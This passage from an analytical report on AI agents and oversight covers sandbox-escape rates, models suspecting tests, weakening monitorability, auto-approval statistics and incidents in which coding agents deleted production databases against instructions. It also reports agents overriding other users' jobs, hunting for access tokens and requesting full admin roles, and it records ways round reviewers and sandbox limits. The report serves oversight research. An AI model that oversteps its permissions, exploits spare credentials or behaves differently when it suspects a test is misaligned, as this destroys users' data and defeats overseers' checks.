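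An owner who looked only at the accounts would have preferred Opus 4.6 to the generous shopkeeper. The owner would have learned of the dishonesty later, from complaints or a fine for price-fixing, and might by then have given the agent a larger budget.

### Sharing a resource with other agents

An agent with a budget will often have to deal with other people's agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) uses 77 scenarios in which several users need the same limited resource. In some runs, a single agent, the coordinator, served every user. In others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message one another. The table shows how close Claude Opus 5 came to the best achievable result.

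| Shared resource | Coordinator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for researchers | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging software changes | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar with urgent patients | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, agents placed a group food order or booked a trip. The coordinator met a special request from one user about twice as often as the separate agents did. Some of these requests concerned safety, such as a request to eat early because of a medication schedule.

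Many agents did nothing. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Another AI model judged whether there had been consent, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones.

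Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, so an organisation that judged its agents by total output would tend to keep the ones that overruled other agents. Users whose jobs disappeared might not learn why.

Shu and Wei expect power to concentrate when one agent is put in charge to fix poor coordination. In the computing budget setting, adding a lead agent improved results at every team size, but a lead that could only give advice also beat the leaderless team. Better coordination therefore did not require giving one agent exclusive control of everyone's jobs. In the food and travel setting, allowing only a lead to place the order made almost no difference. Most failed runs recovered when the software refused to place an order until the agent had read its messages, a rule that took no judgement to enforce and gave no agent more power.

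Coordination can also fail because the agents are too similar. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) studied groups of nine agents that had to divide themselves between two resources. When each agent saw a different random number, nine of 24 groups completed all their jobs, even though the overall split between the resources hardly changed. The numbers carried no useful information about the task, but they gave otherwise identical agents a basis for making different choices.

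### Teams with a shared goal

Agents that work for the same user can still neglect a danger. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both, because treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if everyone else was discharged. A missed case was fatal, so whoever wrote the program had to decide how many deaths to accept to save money.

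In some runs one agent wrote the whole program, and in others a manager agent divided the work among eight more. When Claude Mythos Preview worked in teams, the share of sepsis cases it caught was 59 percentage points lower than when it worked alone. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. An organisation therefore cannot assume that results from one agent, or even from one team on one task, will hold for the next team it sets up.

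Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts. On the sepsis task, teams tested the finished program less often than single agents, noticed harm less often and were less likely to try to fix what they noticed. Across all five models tested, a single agent scored about 24 points higher than a team, but the difference shrank to about 4 points after controlling for these three behaviours. This fits diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The explanation is weaker for the news task, where the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

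Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having agents review one another's work. Naming a safety lead with the power to change any part of the program raised the score by about 26 points on average, though the gain varied by model. The most reliable remedy was to combine the lead with a written safety specification from the manager, which raised the score by about 32 points.

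These remedies restore the choice a single agent would have made, which is the standard Srinivasan and colleagues use, but a hospital might have chosen differently. Its managers could have kept the decision by specifying which target to compromise on. The instructions left that to the software, and the managers would have learned its choice only from the test results. The study also used only Claude models and had no human safety lead, so it is unclear whether a person would supervise eight fast agents as well.

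### Access that nobody granted

An agent that uses access nobody gave it takes a small step towards self-expansion. Help Net Security reported on tests of this behaviour in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5. In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also disclosed security tests in which models had acted outside their operators' intended limits. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes its own case as one of several across the sector.

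The difference between 39% and 3.1% suggests that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour, at least in tests. But 3.1% is high for an agent that works all day. If an agent came across 50 opportunities like those in the test, and the cases were independent, the chance that it would take at least one would be about 79%. Most ordinary tasks offer no such opportunity, so the rate across all tasks should be far lower.

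Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million of the company's own transcripts, which found four incidents of unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems and no others as serious. Three of the four had already come to light in a group of about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet. The rate in this smaller group is more informative than the overall rate about what a model does when it has the opportunity.

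### Models that suspect a test

AI models increasingly recognise that they may be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model could consider this possibility without believing it, or believe it and still behave as it would anywhere else. But a low rate of bad behaviour is much less reassuring if the models almost always suspected they were being tested.

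Suppose, using invented rates, that a model oversteps its permissions in 2% of cases when it suspects a test and in 20% when it does not. If it suspected a test in 96% of test runs and 10% of its real work, it would overstep in about 2.7% of test runs and about 18% of real work. Researchers could look only at the test runs without suspicion, but those make up just 40 of every 1,000. At a true rate of 3%, they should expect about one violation in those 40 runs, too few to estimate the rate reliably.

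A model that suspects it is being tested could also behave worse than it would elsewhere. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the test's developers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake let it reach real systems. A model may act less carefully if it thinks nothing is at stake, and this could also have affected the models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises. Test awareness may therefore make models look too safe in tests of obedience and too dangerous in war games, and nobody yet knows by how much.

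Monitoring agents during real work avoids part of this problem. Typically, one AI model reads another's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. When a model writes less about its plans, it is harder to know why it acted or whether it suspected a test.

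### Overeager help and independent goals

An agent can exceed its permissions because it pursues its user's goal too eagerly, or because it has a goal of its own. One case in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview clearly looks like the first. A researcher asked an early version of the model to stop one evaluation job that was no longer useful. The model stopped all similar jobs, including other users' jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful.

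In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring had found troubling actions in fewer than 0.01% of the Claude Mythos 5.1 outputs it covered, and that these actions served the user's task rather than an independent goal. It found no long-running strategic deception. The model also complied more often than other recent Claude models with instructions to assert things it knew to be false, which suggests too much deference to its operator. But a system hiding its own goal would also try to look helpful, so this evidence depends on how well the monitoring can detect hidden goals.

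Researchers could separate the two explanations more directly by changing what the user's task requires. An overeager agent should stop collecting access once the task is finished, or once it has an approved way to do the work. If an agent kept gathering credentials it had no use for, its behavior would be much harder to explain as overeagerness. This test has limits because the power-seeking theorem concerns agents that keep their options open in order to achieve some other goal, and a long enough task could make almost any extra access look useful.

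Whether a system is overeager or has its own goal, the immediate result is access that nobody granted, but the remedy differs. Clearer limits would probably restrain an overeager system, as they did in Yang and colleagues' experiment. A system with its own goal might obey the same limits only while it expected someone to be watching.

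## Usage data and incidents from AI agents at work

Records of agents' real work cover far more actions than any experiment, and they reduce the doubt about whether a model behaved differently because it suspected a test. But the companies that sell the agents also hold the records and decide what to publish. Most of the detailed figures on how people supervise agents come from one company, Anthropic.

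### A million actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used two sources of data. One was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies build Anthropic's models into their products. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. This sample covers thousands of customers but shows each action in isolation. The other source was Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. To protect privacy, Claude classified the records, and staff checked its judgements against internal data where they could.

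About 80% of the tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. In 73% of calls, a person appeared to be in the loop in some way, and 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible.

The estimate that 73% of calls have a human in the loop is probably too high. In staff checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figure as an upper bound. Some customers may review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic cannot see, which would make the true figure higher. But "in the loop" also covers people who click "approve" without reading, so the share of calls with substantive review could be much lower. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones, where approving every step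 is less practical.

The 0.8% comes to about 8,000 calls. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer, which can't be unsent but usually does little harm. If people were absent from these calls as often as from the rest, roughly 2,200 irreversible actions in the sample went ahead with no human in the loop. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the actions mattered.

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk, and deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. Trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy but 2.2 for risk, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. Hidden code for stealing access keys had the highest average risk, 6.0, but Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest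 groups are security tests.

The groups leave out any task that only a few customers perform, which protects privacy but would also hide a handful of grid operators or weapons makers using agents for dangerous work. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The reassuring averages therefore come largely from work that people can test before release and often undo afterwards.

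The longest stretches of work that agents did alone also grew. In Claude Code, the 99.9th percentile of time between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before declining somewhat. The median stayed at around 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks users' growing trust was part of the cause. Such trust can expand an agent's effective authority even if the agent doesn't improve.

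### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Taken alone, this looks like the behavior of the rational boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, who checks less as the subordinate proves reliable.

However, experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. This suggests that they changed how they supervise rather than simply giving it up, since people who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less as well as approve more. New users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

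The finding is stronger evidence that users pay attention than that they keep agents safe. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users interrupt fewer than 10% of turns. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). A user who often interrupts to get better code may still miss a dangerous command.

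The experienced users may also be unusual. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the study's publication in February averaged about five a day. They probably also gave the agent harder tasks, which would need more correction from any user.

Anthropic concludes that rules should ensure that people are in a position to intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action. This is sensible for work that people can undo, but much less so for an irreversible action that takes a few seconds, because the action is over by the time a user interrupts.

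Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it asked more often than people interrupted it. About 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation, and 12% were to request missing credentials or access. These stops are useful, but they rely on the agent to judge when a person should decide.

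### Automated approval becomes the default

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, so the share refused had fallen by more than half. These figures don't show whether the change came from users becoming less careful, the agent making fewer bad requests, or a different mix of users and prompts.

Anthropic found that by August, 25% of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. In June, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let the agent run some commands without asking, and many of these rules were very broad. For example, a rule that allows Python lets the agent do almost anything the user can, including delete a database.

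Auto mode became the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for new sessions in most of its other apps. Many users of those apps are not programmers, but the safety data Anthropic published with the August change cover only Claude Code.

A default matters because many people never change it. The old default left users with the power to approve each action, though they mostly said yes, while the new one gives that power to a model unless users change the setting. The grid operator's third year is similar, since the switch moves unless somebody prevents it.

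The automated check reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot sway its decision. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change but had not given it permission to overwrite the project's history. The check therefore decides what a user's words authorise as well as whether an action is dangerous, and a user who never sees the decision cannot correct the interpretation.

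*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes to review. Vorwerck works for Anthropic and interviewed satisfied customers, but even they kept some decisions for themselves. An engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking every action by hand when working on live infrastructure, and a manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both personally chose to keep human review for actions that are hard to reverse, much as Shu and Wei recommend.

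### Comparing flagged sessions

Anthropic's main evidence from real work that automated approval ("auto mode") is safer than manual approval comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that allowed the company to use their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent did and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The rate was lower with auto mode at every level of severity.

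These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they do not measure how often harm occurred across all sessions. In the table below, the first two rows are invented, and the safety systems flag auto mode sessions three times as often.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
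| Harmful sessions | 63 | 72 |

Auto mode would then be slightly worse overall. The ranking changes once the flagging rate under auto mode is about 2.6 times the rate under manual approval. Nothing suggests the true ratio is that high, and it could just as easily be below one, which would make auto mode look even better.

Users also chose their own mode at the time. If people who work on live systems are more likely to insist on manual approval, as the Gusto engineer does, manual sessions would offer more opportunities for serious harm, making auto mode look safer than it is. But longer auto mode sessions contain more actions that could go wrong, which would make auto mode look worse. Randomly assigning the mode among willing users would resolve much of this uncertainty. The experiment with 1,053 testers avoided the selection problem because it applied both methods to the same commands.

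### Evidence from outside Anthropic

OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer for Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex can use a set of folders and commands, called a sandbox, without asking, but needs approval for anything outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of use within OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three.

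People now face only three of the 720 requests they would have faced under manual approval, and by design a model has already refused those three. People keep some authority through the sandbox, because whoever sets its limits determines what the agent can do in the other 9,280 cases. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, for example, the company's settings for its own staff let the reviewer approve even high-risk actions if the user has given enough authorisation, but require Codex to operate inside a sandbox.

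Trębacz and colleagues found the same habits among OpenAI's staff that Anthropic had found among its customers. A sizable minority of the staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the restrictions off. An agent with that permission could escape its limits without breaking any rule, and the person who wrote the setting may not have noticed that it allowed this.

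Testers misled the reviewer into approving actions it should have stopped, and it missed about 10% of artificial cases in which an agent overreached. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that it does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold, with an automated classifier estimating how long each task would take an experienced person. More than 10% of users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, which makes Codex, and the figures measure how much people delegate,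 not how closely they supervise. But longer tasks probably make it harder to review every step, as do parallel agents, because users must divide their attention among them.

Use of AI agents is still very uneven. About 17% of organisations' ChatGPT or Codex users had used Codex in the previous four weeks, up from almost none in August 2025, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). Among individual users, the share was less than 1%. Within OpenAI, nearly everyone uses Codex every week.

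Studies that do not rely on a company's records suggest that developers care about limits but do not always enforce them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Most set firmer limits on sensitive data, privileged access and destructive actions than on routine work, but time pressure and trust affected how closely they checked what agents did. Standing "don't ask again" rules treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. Salerno and colleagues advise toolmakers against this, because repeated approval may only reflect fatigue.

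In 59% of their answers about granting agents more autonomy, developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked for agents with firm limits, visible actions or a way to undo those actions. One developer wanted to decide what the agent could delete or deploy "without having to supervise every action". Developers who found supervision more demanding were more likely to say that they approved code they did not fully understand. The survey cannot show which caused which, but the pattern would be consistent with reviewers being overloaded.

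### Deleted databases

Usage data show little about the rare cases where an agent does serious damage, so the best evidence on those comes from individual incidents. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved, but Cyera sells security software, and the failure rate can't be calculated without a count of successes.

Some reports may also blame an agent for a loss that had another cause. In October 2026, the Swedish channel TV4 postponed a reality show a month before its premiere. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) cited a newspaper's unnamed sources, who claimed that the production company had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the whole season. Two days later, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reported that TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup.

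An early case that drew wide attention involved Replit, whose AI agent builds and runs software for customers. AI Eng Simplified's *It took 9 seconds three months of data gone* reports that in July 2025 the agent wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze". The user, software investor Jason Lemkin, had told the agent not to make changes, but it still had the technical ability to alter the live database. Lemkin later reported that a rollback had restored the data, although the agent had said this was impossible.

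In a case reported in March 2026, Claude Code deleted the database and backups of DataTalks.Club, a teaching site run by Alexey Grigorev. He was using the agent to move another project, AI Shipping Labs, onto cloud infrastructure that DataTalks.Club already used. The agent had access to Terraform, a tool that can build or destroy a company's entire cloud infrastructure. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that the agent was trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) attributes the loss to overreliance and insufficient safeguards. Amazon, which hosted the site, restored the data within 24 hours of Grigorev paying for faster support. He then added backups, daily restore tests and protection against deletion, but did not change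 anything about the agent.

### A token for the wrong job

The best-documented case of 2026 also involved a credential that nobody had meant the agent to use. PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Claude Opus 4.6 through Cursor, a coding tool, for routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent ran into a credential problem on 24 April and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of cloud storage. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to send the command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The command deleted the live database in nine seconds.

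Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the token had the widest access possible, covering everything in the account. Crane complains that Railway offered no way to restrict such tokens. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed but that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Railway's system carried out the request because it came with a valid credential. The agent had the technical permission to delete the volume, but no person had decided to give it that power.

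The loss looked permanent for more than 30 hours. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails, while customers arrived to collect cars. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, from separate disaster backups.

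The same deletion would have been easy to reverse if Crane or the agent had used Railway's website, which kept deleted volumes for 48 hours. Only the direct route the agent took deleted them at once, and Railway has since added the same delay there. Whether an action can be reversed can therefore depend on how people build the system around it, and engineers can sometimes make an irreversible decision reversible by adding a short delay. This also makes figures such as Anthropic's 0.8% uncertain, because a classifier given only a single action may have no information about whether a backup exists.

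Crane accepts some of the blame. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes the founder as saying "our mistake was having a production key on our computer". But the agent took a destructive action despite written instructions not to do so unless asked. Those instructions would have been far more effective if Railway had also required a person to confirm such actions.

### Reaching for more access

The clearest attempt to obtain excessive access occurred inside Anthropic. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, but Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control over the company's cloud account, which is a critical resource. Auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the action, so nothing had to be undone. Anthropic does not specify who would have received the role, so the agent may have been giving another person or program too much power, or trying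 to expand its own.

In a similar case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent met a login error and, without asking, began searching settings files for other access tokens. In another, an agent tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have ended training runs on hundreds of chips. Anthropic's check blocked both agents. Anthropic picked these cases to show that the check works, so they are weak evidence of how often it fails.

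None of these incidents gives good reason to suspect hostile intent. Anthropic distinguishes four causes of dangerous actions: eagerness to finish the task, honest mistakes, hidden instructions from an attacker, and a goal of the model's own. It says it does not currently see the last in practice. The PocketOS agent seems to have been too eager when it used a token from an unrelated file, and mistaken when it assumed the deletion would affect only the test environment.

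Part of this explanation comes from the agent, which wrote a "confession" when Crane asked why it had acted. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* quotes the agent as saying it had guessed and not verified. Replit's agent likewise attributed its behaviour to panic. Such statements are weak evidence, because a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct.

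The PocketOS agent's use of the token is more informative. The token gave it access to everything in the account. According to Crane, the agent made a single call, which destroyed the database and immediately drew attention to the token. An agent trying to gain power would have had reason to hide its access or create more credentials.

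## Cases from markets, nuclear command and government

Institutions let machines make high-stakes decisions long before AI agents were deleting databases. Most of these machines followed fixed rules and had no goals of their own, so their failures are good evidence that speed, dependence and weak review can cause harm without hostile intent.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated together and released their findings that September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes those findings at length and adds an analysis of the trading records.

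A mutual fund company decided to protect the shares it held against a fall in the market by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures tied to the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. People decided what to sell and how much, and a program set the timing. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly this completed the sale.

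Trading volume is usually a fair guide to how much selling a market can absorb, but it is a poor one in a panic, when traders who want to get rid of contracts quickly may just pass them back and forth. If this raises volume from 30,000 contracts a minute to 60,000, the program's sales rise in turn from 2,700 to 5,400, even though no new buyers have arrived.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling |
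| 2:32 to 2:45 | It sells about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the level at the start of the day, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and prices stabilise |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program kept selling as prices recovered, until 2:51 p.m. It had no rule for a crash, so it traded as usual.

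The market could run out of buyers without any malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days. Those traders and the other intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, replied that the fund's sale made up only 1.3% of the day's volume. Others were certainly selling too, and FOW's figures imply that the fund accounted for less than half of the net selling by investors (as opposed to intermediaries) in the worst 13 minutes. But the day's volume is not very relevant, because the market had almost no buyers left at 2:45.

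The exchange's software stopped the fall. It pauses trading when a chain of automatic orders would move the price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders can place, change and cancel orders, but no trades go through, and an auction then sets a new starting price. The five-second pause was far too short for a committee to meet, or for most people to understand what was happening. People kept control by setting the limit and the response in advance.

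### Undoing trades after the close

The worst prices came in individual shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. After the close, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, cancelled them. They could do this because each trade was an entry in a record that identified both parties, and existing rules let them undo obvious errors.

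Relief was uneven, since an investor whose automatic order had sold a share at 55% below its earlier price got nothing back. Cancellation could also harm a trader who had bought shares at the bottom and resold them, because the trader might lose the purchase but still owe the shares to the next buyer. More decisions come to depend on a trade as time passes, so the period in which anyone can easily undo it is short.

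By August 2010, the SEC was testing pauses in trading individual shares and working on clearer rules for cancelling trades. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* lists the thresholds the SEC proposed. Exchanges would cancel a trade if its price was at least a set percentage away from the price that triggered the pause: 10% for shares up to $25, 5% for shares up to $50, and 3% for more expensive ones. For example, if a fall to $36 triggered a pause, exchanges would cancel trades at $34.20 or less. Traders would then know in advance which machine decisions would stand.

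### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A software failure at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US listed shares, tested these rules on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician had failed to install new code on one of the eight servers of Knight's order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. That server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched it on. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and had not retested the function.

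When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., the eighth server began filling 212 small customer orders and kept trading after they were filled. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff had formal authority over the router throughout, but they lacked the information and procedures to use it. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the router or displayed on the monitoring screen. Senior staff saw the positions growing but could not quickly tell where they came from.

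Knight also had no procedure for shutting the router down, so its engineers tried to repair it while it traded. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. An automatic limit on the firm's total position would probably have helped much more than extra reviewers, who would have faced the same confusing screen.

Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote real prices, a mistake that cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

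Most of the 2012 trades stood. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in six stocks, although prices had moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks where Knight accounted for over half the volume. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, refused to go beyond the existing rules because she saw no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes. A group of firms rescued Knight, but its shareholders lost 70% of their equity. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

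Schapiro's refusal reflects a difficulty with making machine decisions reversible. Cancelling trades protects bystanders, but if regulators cancelled every bad trade, firms would have less reason to test their software. Pauses weaken that incentive less, because they limit losses without refunding them. According to CMS's *SEC* (2012), Schapiro said in a statement that the measures adopted after the 2010 crash had helped to limit the impact of Knight's error. The industry then proposed "kill switches" that would let exchanges cut off a faulty firm, so that stopping it would no longer depend on its own staff.

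### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

Nobody can undo a missile strike, so nuclear safeguards have to work before the launch. On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer at the Soviet command centre for early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and a few minutes later several more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false, and many popular accounts credit him with saving the world. In the Arms Control Association's account, Petrov defied protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow, reasoning that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. Physics Today adds that he distrusted the new satellites and that the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual.

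Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, disputes this conclusion. The alarm apparently went up the chain automatically, as far as the General Staff, and higher command centres would probably have recognised it as false anyway. Even if they had not, they would at most have issued a preliminary command. This would have connected the system that carries launch orders, which is physically disconnected in peacetime, but not ordered a launch. The leadership would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

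Podvig's website, the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), still praises Petrov's courage, because the satellites' designers took particular pride in having computers rather than people assess the signals. Chatham House takes a position between the two accounts and credits Petrov with calming a situation that could have led to a preliminary command. Almost no Soviet documents on such incidents are available, so Podvig relies largely on interviews, memoirs and what is known of the procedures. Those procedures make his version more convincing. If it is right, the computer could alarm military leaders but could not start anything irreversible, and the main safeguard was a strategy that let everyone wait.

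Petrov's doubts were easier to justify because the equipment had a poor record. The satellite system had formally entered service only nine months earlier, and investigators reportedly found that its software had misread a signal in difficult lighting. Podvig describes another fault, in the mid-1970s, that sent a false order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the mistake. By contrast, Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one dangerous command in seven. Soviet officers expected a real war to follow a long crisis, which gave them grounds for doubt independent of the machine.

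A more reliable warning system would raise fewer false alarms, but an officer who doubted one would find it much harder to persuade anybody.

### Perimeter

Waiting for explosions meant that an attack could kill everyone entitled to order a response. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to deal with this. Its command rockets would send launch orders to missile silos, bypassing the rest of the chain of command. According to Podvig, a reserve command post could give the order only if the preliminary command had gone out, nuclear explosions had occurred, and the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were lost.

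Sources disagree about who would then decide. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) calls Perimeter "semiautomated" and describes three officers in a bunker launching the rockets. Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, a book extract, gives the decision to one low-ranking officer after the system has run its checks. A 2012 West Hawaii Today article about Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who had visited the bunkers, gives it to a handful of duty officers. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* compares Perimeter to an American rocket system that required an active human decision.

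Podvig considers the operators' degree of autonomy unknown. Soviet documents suggest that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode that they would switch on in a dangerous period, after warning the enemy. The idea lacked support among Soviet leaders, and the same documents indicate that the system never operated this way. The popular image of a machine that could start a nuclear war alone is therefore probably wrong.

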